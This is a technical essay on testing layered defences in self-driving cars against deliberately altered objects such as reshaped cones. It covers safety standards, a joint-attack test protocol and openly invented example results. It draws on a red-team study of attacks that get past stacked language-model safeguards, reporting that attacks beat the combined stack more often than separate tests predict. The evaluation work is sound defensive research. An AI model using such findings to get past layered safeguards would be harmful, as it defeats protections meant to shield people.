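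A knock or a software error can corrupt the calibration, which records how a car's sensors are positioned relative to one another. Every sensor may then appear to work normally while the fused positions are wrong. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* points out that a fusion network cannot fix this by giving one sensor more weight than another, so developers have to monitor the calibration itself.

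### Splitting a safety requirement under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for faults in road vehicles' electronics and software. It assigns each safety requirement a level from A to D according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. BMW's framework gives the example of a lane-keeping system that suddenly steers hard. A driver cannot control that even with both hands on the wheel, so the protection against it must meet level D.

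Part 9 of the 2018 edition lets engineers split a requirement between redundant elements. Two level B elements can together meet a level D requirement, as can one at level C and one at level A. This is attractive because level D elements require much stricter development and checking.

The split is valid only if the elements are sufficiently independent, which engineers must support with a *dependent failure analysis*. They look for cascading failures, where a fault in one element causes the other to fail, and for common causes that make both fail. Typical common causes are a shared power supply, a shared input signal, heat or vibration, and a design error that both elements inherit from the same specification or tool. Using the same component or program twice is generally not enough, since both copies contain the same errors.

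In the running example, the analysis should find that two layers share the car's own speed signal, if they do, or that a brake reads only the detectors' object list. It may miss a cone that fools both detectors, because the link between them in that case is the object they are both supposed to observe, and no engineer would remove that link.

The letters in "B plus B equals D" describe how rigorously engineers develop each element, not how often it detects a hazard, so splitting a requirement is not the same as multiplying miss rates. The split also does not relax the limit on random hardware failures for the whole system. According to BMW's framework, engineers have no broadly accepted way to validate software reliability statistically, so standards prescribe development methods instead.

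ISO 26262 fits perception networks badly. It assumes that engineers can resolve every error they identify, but however long they test a pedestrian detector, they will keep finding cases it misses. It also assumes that the car's specified behaviour is safe, and covers only deviations from it.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, fills part of this gap. It covers dangerous behaviour that occurs without any fault, for instance because a detector performs poorly in low sun. For cars that drive themselves, it suggests translating an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for its components. To do that, developers would have to decide whether to multiply the components' failure probabilities. According to BMW's framework, the standard is vague about how to set the targets. ISO/PAS 8800, a later document on AI in vehicles, doesn't explain this either, because it assumes that someone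 has already set the targets for the AI component. BMW's framework uses stochastic simulation to address this omission.

### Rules on deliberate attacks

ISO 21448 does not cover cybersecurity threats, which fall under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021. Under that standard, manufacturers identify possible attacks, estimate the damage and rate how feasible each attack is. One of its rating methods is based on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attacker would need, which is close to the attack budget described earlier. The resulting rating helps manufacturers set priorities, but it is not a miss rate, and a developer cannot multiply the ratings of several layers to get a miss rate for the stack.

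A printed cone does not clearly fall to either the safety team or the security team. It involves no break-in to the car's computers, and the detector that misses it is working as designed. A safety team might regard it as a security problem because someone made it on purpose, while a security team might regard it as a detector limitation. BMW's framework warns of responsibility gaps where the safety standards meet, though it does not discuss this case. A manufacturer can avoid the gap by assigning one team to attack the complete perception stack.

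UN Regulation No. 155, in force since 2021, requires manufacturers to run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type and test their countermeasures. The threats listed in its annex mostly concern servers, communication channels, software updates and stored data. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires that cyberattacks not impair the system, and manufacturers demonstrate this by complying with Regulation No. 155. Neither regulation sets a maximum miss rate for objects altered to deceive the sensors or gives a rule for combining the miss rates of several layers.

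## A test protocol that would justify multiplying

Developers have no official rule to follow, so those who want to multiply miss rates need test results that support it for their own stack. Of the three ways to test how layers fail together, only one measures what an attacker can do to the finished car.

### Three measurements of a stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed, who studied safeguards around language models, separate the measurements like this:

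| What the testers do | What they learn |
|---|---|
| Attack each layer on its own, with a new attack for each | Whether the same scenes are vulnerable for several layers |
| Score every layer on the same attacks | How often several layers miss the same attack |
| Attack the assembled stack | How often an attacker beats the stack |

Suppose that on one bend a cone covered in stickers can fool the camera detector and a dented cone can fool the LiDAR detector. If the testers attack each detector separately, they will count this bend as a failure for both, even if each detector finds the cone that fools the other. Scoring both detectors on both cones would correct that, but the testers still would not know whether a cone with both stickers and dents would fool the two detectors at once.

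Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards separately, using the same 100 requests each time, and recorded which requests got through. As a baseline, they also ran the attack three times against the model with no safeguard. The results of any two baseline runs had an average correlation of 0.62, mainly because some requests get through more easily than others. Five of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a higher correlation than this, by at most 0.026. The uncertainty interval for a single pair was typically 0.34 wide, so no pair's failures were clearly more correlated than repeated attacks on the unprotected model.

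Correlation that comes from easy requests raises the joint miss rate just as much as correlation that comes from a shared flaw, so this result is not good news for a designer. The comparison with 0.62 means only that we cannot tell from the data which safeguards share a flaw.

The next table compares ways of estimating the attacker's success rate. The products are calculated from the published rates.

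| Stack | Product of the separate rates | Requests where every separate attack succeeded | Attack on the assembled stack | Best safeguard alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two text filters | 53% | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Six safeguards | 14% | 47% | 57% | 65% |

In the five stacks where the comparison was precise enough, the attacker beat the assembled stack on 7 to 10 more requests per hundred than the separate attacks suggested. Multiplying the separate success rates underestimated the attacker by even more, partly because the attack succeeded on only 74% of requests with no safeguard. Most of the six safeguards barely changed that figure, so multiplying credits the stack six times for the same 26% of failures.

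Estimates from single-layer tests also understated the false alarm rate. When tested one at a time, the seven safeguards refused 60% of a set of harmless requests between them. The assembled stack refused 83%, and the additional 23 percentage points were requests that no safeguard had refused alone.

Some of this may not carry over to vehicles. The safeguards all protect the same language model and run in sequence, and two of them change what the model does with a request, while a car's camera and LiDAR detectors work in parallel on separate data. Most of the safeguards were almost useless against the attack, and the experiment covered only two small models and 100 requests. The error could also go the other way, since Alotaibi and Ahmed note that attacks satisfying every layer at once can be much rarer than separate tests suggest, as with the cone whose shade can fool either detector but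 not both at once. The distinction between the three measurements doesn't depend on language models, though, and vehicle developers need it for the same reason.

### What the developers have to show

Write C, L and B again for a miss by the camera detector, the LiDAR detector and the brake. The chain rule

P(all miss) = P(C) × P(L given C) × P(B given C and L)

holds for any set of attacks, provided that every term refers to the same set. For a joint attack, the set consists of the cones that the joint search produces, one for each scene.

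The developers would like to multiply q_C, q_L and q_B, the miss rates that an attacker achieves by targeting each layer alone, but these rates come from different cones. If the camera detector withstands every permitted cone in a scene, it also withstands the cone from the joint search. P(C) therefore cannot exceed q_C, as long as the search against the camera detector was thorough. The product q_C × q_L × q_B is then a safe estimate if the conditional rates are no higher than the separate ones.

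If they are higher, the developers need to know by how much. Define the excess factors

k_L = P(L given C) / q_L and k_B = P(B given C and L) / q_B

Then

joint miss rate ≤ k_L × k_B × q_C × q_L × q_B

For two layers, k_L plays the same role as *c* in the c-approximate independence of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, but for attacks instead of recorded driving. If tests show that k_L × k_B is at most 2, the developers in the running example can claim a joint miss rate of 0.2%.

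The following steps would produce the evidence:

1. State the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget.
2. Draw scenes at random from the conditions in which the car will drive.
3. Attack each layer, each pair of layers and the whole stack in every scene.
4. Record the output of every layer on every attack.
5. Report the results by scene difficulty as well as overall.
6. Confirm that the attacks work on a car without the layer under test.
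7. Increase the search effort until the success rate levels off.
8. Have a team that did not build the layers attack them too.
9. Report confidence intervals and apply a pass mark set beforehand.
10. Repeat the test after any change.

### Choosing the attacker and the scenes

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask researchers to state the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, because otherwise no experiment could disprove the claim that a defence works. They advise assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence except secrets that the defender can easily replace and that nobody can extract by querying the system. A random number drawn for each camera frame would qualify as such a secret, but the existence of an emergency brake would not, because anyone who owns the car can discover it.

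For the running example, the statement might be that the attacker wants a car travelling at 10 m/s to hit a stationary cone. They have a copy of the software, may move any point on the cone's surface by up to 2 cm but may not repaint it, and can run 4,000 optimisation steps per scene.

Like Cao and colleagues, developers can keep only scenes where the car detects the unaltered object, but they need to use the same scenes for every layer. If they drop scenes separately for each layer, the three miss rates will refer to different scenes, and premise 2 will fail again.

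The scenes should vary in road, weather, light and speed. Many scenes from a few roads give less information than the same number of independent scenes. If testers take *m* scenes from each road, and the outcomes on one road have a correlation of *r*, then *n* scenes give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With 20 scenes on each of 500 roads and an *r* of 0.1, 10,000 scenes are equivalent to about 3,400 independent ones.

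Almost all of these trials would have to take place in simulation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a simulator can be accurate for one way of driving and wrong for another, because the new behaviour may provoke reactions that nobody modelled. Similarly, a simulator that reproduces LiDAR readings of ordinary cones may not reproduce those of dented ones. Developers should therefore print a random sample of the cones and drive towards them. The sample should include cones that failed to fool the system in simulation, since some of them might succeed on a road.

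### Attacking every combination

A stack of three layers has seven targets to test: each layer alone, each of the three pairs, and the whole stack. A stack of *n* layers has 2ⁿ − 1 targets, so seven layers have 127. If each attack takes three hours on one graphics processor, as Cheng and colleagues' patches did, attacking all seven targets of the three-layer stack in each of 10,000 scenes would take 1,000 processors nearly nine days.

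Any cone that beats a pair of layers also beats each layer alone, so developers only need to attack a pair in scenes where both of its layers have been beaten separately, and the whole stack in scenes where all three have. If each layer is beaten in 1,000 of the 10,000 scenes, and the scenes overlap about as often as chance predicts, this takes about 30,300 searches instead of 70,000. This assumes the single-layer searches missed no attacks. The search by He and colleagues against a single layer did miss some, so developers should also run the joint search on a random sample of the skipped scenes.

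The pairs are worth testing because an added layer can make a defence worse. Tramèr and colleagues examined several defences that combined adversarial training with another technique, and many of them were less robust than adversarial training alone. Their designers had trained them on attacks too weak to find the network's real vulnerabilities.

Recording every layer's output on every cone adds little computation, because scoring a finished cone takes one run of the networks, while the search for it takes thousands. The record also lets testers compare the layers on the same attacks. If a cone designed against the camera detector alone beats the whole stack in a scene where the joint search failed, testers should count that scene as a joint miss and investigate why the joint search was too weak.

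Each search needs its own random numbers. In an earlier version of their work, Alotaibi and Ahmed reused the same random numbers for different safeguards. When neither of two safeguards interfered with the attack, both searches followed the same path, so the safeguards appeared to fail together only because the searches were identical.

### Making sure the attacks are strong enough

A layer should get no credit for stopping an attack that would have failed anyway. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts on the more resistant of their two language models. But hardly any of those prompts would have worked against the unprotected model, and the attacker succeeded on almost the same prompts with the safeguard as without it.

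Vehicle tests can go wrong in the same way. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, none of the original attacks made a car run a stop sign. Testers could credit a consistency check with a 50% miss rate for flagging half of those stickers, even though it prevented no violations. They should therefore run each attack on a car without the layer being tested and count only the attacks that succeed there. For the emergency brake, that means counting only cones the car would hit without it.

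Testers can check whether a search ran long enough by plotting successful attacks against optimisation steps. If 4,000 steps yield no more successful attacks than 2,000, running the search longer probably won't help, although a different method might. Testers should also record whether the loss was still falling when each search stopped. Alotaibi and Ahmed's search reached nearly the best possible value of its objective on one model but stopped well short on the other. They reported some of the failures on the second model as cases where the search found no attack within its budget, not as successes for the safeguard.

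Designers are poorly placed to attack their own defence. Carlini and colleagues observe that after long work on a defence it is easy to assume that it works, especially when the standard attacks fail. They want researchers to then try as hard as possible to break it. Tramèr and colleagues' thirteen cases suggest that few designers manage this, which is the main argument for having a second, separate team attack the stack. That team needs the source code, the cut-offs and the freedom to choose its own methods. Any scene in which either team beats the stack should count as a joint miss.

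Tramèr and colleagues suspect that designers borrow old attacks because published papers usually describe only the attack that finally worked. Their own paper therefore describes their reasoning and experiments for each defence. A vehicle team that records its failed attacks would likewise help whoever tests the next version.

### Sorting scenes by difficulty

Testers need a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the layers they are comparing. Alotaibi and Ahmed used the attack's success rate on each request with no safeguard. Controlling for this removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards on one model and 34% on the other. For a car, testers could use the attack's success rate against a detector outside the stack, or distance, weather and light.

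Sorting the scenes by difficulty can show whether the layers share a weakness beyond all doing worse on hard scenes. It also matters because an attacker can choose a hard scene.

### A pass mark set in advance

If the attack defeats each of three layers in 10% of scenes, multiplying predicts ten joint misses in 10,000 scenes. Chance alone could easily produce seven or fourteen, so the developers have to decide beforehand how large an excess they will accept. For example, to show that the joint miss rate is less than twice the product, they can require 12 or fewer joint misses. A stack whose true rate is twice the product would pass only about 4% of the time, while one whose true rate equals the product would pass 79% of the time.

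With a smaller test, a good stack would fail more often. In 6,000 scenes the limit would be six joint misses, and a stack for which multiplying is exactly right would pass only 61% of the time.

Testers should also run each search several times. Alotaibi and Ahmed's first two runs on the more resistant model gave a baseline correlation of 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. Adding a third run lowered the average baseline to 0.30, and eight pairs exceeded it.

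### Two invented test results

The counts below are invented. The developers of two cars, A and B, each run the protocol in 10,000 scenes.

| Scenes, out of 10,000, in which | Stack A | Stack B |
|---|---|---|
| A cone designed against the camera detector beats it | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| That cone also beats the LiDAR detector | 95 | 95 |
| That cone also beats the brake | 6 | 6 |
| A cone designed against the LiDAR detector beats it | 1,000 | 1,000 |
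| A cone designed against the brake beats it | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The joint attack's cone beats the camera detector | 940 | 520 |
| That cone also beats the LiDAR detector | 97 | 260 |
| That cone also beats the brake | 10 | 120 |

For stack A, the chain rule gives

0.094 × 0.103 × 0.103 = 0.0010

The conditional rates of 10.3% are close to the separate rates of 10%. The ten joint misses are within the pass mark, and the 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. The developers can say that multiplying is accurate to within a factor of two for these scenes and this attacker.

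For stack B, it gives

0.052 × 0.50 × 0.46 = 0.012

or 1.2%, twelve times the product, with an interval from 1.0% to 1.4%. The excess factors are 5 for the LiDAR detector and 4.6 for the brake. The joint attack beats the camera detector less often than the camera-only attack does, because the cone also has to fool the other layers. But half of the cones that beat the camera detector also beat the LiDAR detector.

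The first five rows are the same for both stacks. In the scenes where a cone designed against the camera detector fools it, the LiDAR detector misses that cone about 10% of the time, as it would if the two detectors failed independently. Developers who stopped testing there would have multiplied the rates for stack B too and understated its joint miss rate by a factor of twelve.

Stack A's developers still have to check the difficult scenes separately. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 scenes involve rain at dusk, that the attack defeats each layer in 160 of these, and that four of the ten joint misses occur there. Multiplying works within this group as well, since 0.16³ is 0.41% and the observed rate is 0.4%. But an attacker who waits for rain at dusk succeeds four times as often as the overall rate of 0.1%, and with only four misses the true rate in these scenes could be anywhere from 0.1%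 to 1.0%. The developers should either quote the rate for rain or, as BMW does, have the car hand back control when it rains.

### How much data low correlation requires

Developers might hope to avoid a joint test of this size by showing that φ is close to zero. As already described, that takes about as much data as a direct test, because φ has to be about as small as *p*, the miss rate of each layer. In the best case, where the true φ and its estimate are both exactly zero, Gottschalk and colleagues put the number of paired trials for two layers at

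N ≥ z² / p²

where *z* depends on the required confidence. Gottschalk and colleagues give z² as 2.7 for 95% confidence and 13.8 for 99.99%. (These are the values for a one-sided test, although they derive the formula from a two-sided interval. One-sided is the sensible choice here, because a negative correlation does no harm.)

Testing the joint miss rate directly takes 3.0/p² and 9.2/p² trials at the same confidence levels, if no attack gets past both layers. At the lower level, for two layers that each miss 10% of attacks, proving low correlation takes 271 trials and the direct test takes 300. If each layer misses one attack in 1,000, the tests take 2.7 million and 3 million trials. At the higher level, the correlation test needs about 50% more trials than the direct test.

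Even these figures make the correlation test look better than it is. If φ is as large as *p*, the joint miss rate is still almost twice the product, 1.9% instead of 1% for the 10% layers. The formula also assumes that estimates of φ follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when joint misses are rare, and independence predicts fewer than three in 271 trials. Counting joint misses directly avoids the approximation. If the count exactly matches the number that multiplying predicts, that number must be at least six for the developers to rule out a joint miss rate of twice the product with 95% confidence. That takes 600 trials for two layers at 10% and 6,000 for three. Ruling out a rate 50% above the product takes about 17 expected joint misses, or 17,000 trials for three layers.

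Testing the third layer takes many trials because only attacks that get past the first two detectors are informative. If the layers are independent, that is about 100 of 10,000 joint attacks, and P(B given C and L) has to be estimated from those 100.

### When the protocol is worth its cost

One objection is that this protocol already measures the joint miss rate that the developers wanted to calculate by multiplying. To justify multiplying for stack A, they attacked the assembled stack in 10,000 scenes and found a joint miss rate of 0.1%. They can report that number and ignore the product. The other six attacks per scene added work without improving the estimate.

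For a finished stack under one stated attacker, the objection is right. Alotaibi and Ahmed come close to this view. They recommend testing each layer alone, because it takes little effort and shows which layers have any effect, but they do not recommend combining the results into an estimate for the stack. Developers who need only one number for one software version should attack only the whole stack.

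The extra records are more useful when developers replace a layer. Suppose stack A's developers install a new LiDAR detector. Any cone that beats the new stack must also beat the camera detector and the brake, which have not changed. If the original test found cones that beat this pair in 101 of the 10,000 scenes, the developers need to run a new joint attack only on those 101, plus a random sample of the others to check the earlier search. If the attack beats the new stack in ten of the 101, the joint miss rate is again 0.1%, and the test has taken roughly a hundredth of the original computation.

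This follows from the chain rule, which does not require independence. But the attacker has to design new cones, because running the new detector on the old ones gives only a lower limit on its miss rate. The saving disappears if the brake reads the LiDAR detector's object list, because changing the detector then changes two layers.

Developers may also want to make claims about miss rates too low to measure. Three independent layers that each miss one attack in 1,000 would jointly miss one in a billion, and no one can run billions of attacks. Developers can instead raise the attacker's budget until the layers fail often, measure φ there, and repeat at smaller budgets. Hardware engineers similarly test parts at high temperatures to estimate how long they will last in normal use.

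The ratio of the joint rate to the product is misleading in such a test, because the same correlation φ raises this ratio far more when the layers' miss rates are low. The developers would have to show that φ shrinks in step with the miss rate, and then assume that it continues to do so below the lowest rate they tested. Gottschalk and colleagues remark that correlations as low as 0.01 are rare in nature. Where it applies, the conditional-independence bound avoids this extrapolation, but it requires each layer's worst-case miss rate in every scene the attacker could choose.

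This kind of argument is weaker than a measurement, but it is better than multiplying without any joint test, because other engineers can see the assumption and try to disprove it.

### What a passing result covers

Stack A's result applies to the population of scenes from which the developers sampled and to the attacks their teams found. The interval of 0.05% to 0.18% accounts for chance in drawing the scenes, but not for cones that the searches missed. If the teams found attacks in only half of the scenes where the stack can be defeated, the true rate is 0.2%, which is outside the interval.

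More testing reduces this problem but cannot remove it. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender must show that no attack works, and failed attacks are evidence of this but not proof. When Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven-layer stack withstood all 300 attempts on the more resistant model, they reported no successful attack within the stated search budget rather than a rate of zero.

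The stated budget also limits the claim. Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack outside the limits of a defence's robustness claim does not refute that claim, though it may show that the defence has little practical use. The budget in the running example allows only changes of shape, so it excludes a repainted cone. If a repainted cone gets past the stack, the developers' claim remains true, but the car still hits the cone. The budget should therefore be based on what people can do on a road, even if that makes the searches harder to run.

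The miss rate also doesn't include the probability that someone attacks. Carlini and colleagues doubt that many real attackers have a financial reason to harm self-driving cars. Developers may take that into account when they estimate crashes per year, but it should not lower the miss rate.

Test results also go out of date. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that after a change to a single line of a car's planning software, nobody can be sure that the earlier test miles still count. Retraining a detector changes millions of parameters at once, so developers can infer little about the new stack from the old joint miss rate. They also need new tests when researchers publish a stronger attack, even if the car's software hasn't changed.

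### How published guidance compares

Much of the protocol follows existing advice for testing a single defence. Carlini and colleagues ask for a stated attacker, attacks designed for the specific defence, and a range of methods with carefully chosen settings. They consider resisting attackers who are unaware of the defence a bare minimum, and see no justification for studying that case. They describe two common measures of robustness, the worst result an attacker can achieve within a fixed budget and the average size of the smallest change that works. Only the fixed-budget measure, which He and colleagues did not report, gives a miss rate that a developer could multiply.

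Researchers have turned this advice into a checklist. A revised text of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through it item by item, including a plot of attack success against budget, a random search and a check that attacks designed for the defence do better than other attacks. A checklist makes it easier to see which tests were left out. But the designers of the defence filled it in themselves, and most of the designers in Tramèr and colleagues' study had also run adaptive tests in good faith.

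Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the complete defence where possible, starting with the simplest attack and adding complexity only when that fails. They also found that a complicated defence often depends on one or two parts, and attacking just those can be enough. For a vehicle stack, the tests on single layers and pairs would help an attack team find those parts.

Khan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found too little real-world testing, a bias towards short-term evaluation, and no defences that account for consistency between sensors. Zhou and colleagues tested camera-radar fusion against eight camera attacks and three radar attacks, but attacked only one sensor at a time. They did not test the 24 possible pairs of a camera attack and a radar attack, or any single object designed to mislead both sensors. A joint miss rate has to include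 both kinds of attack.
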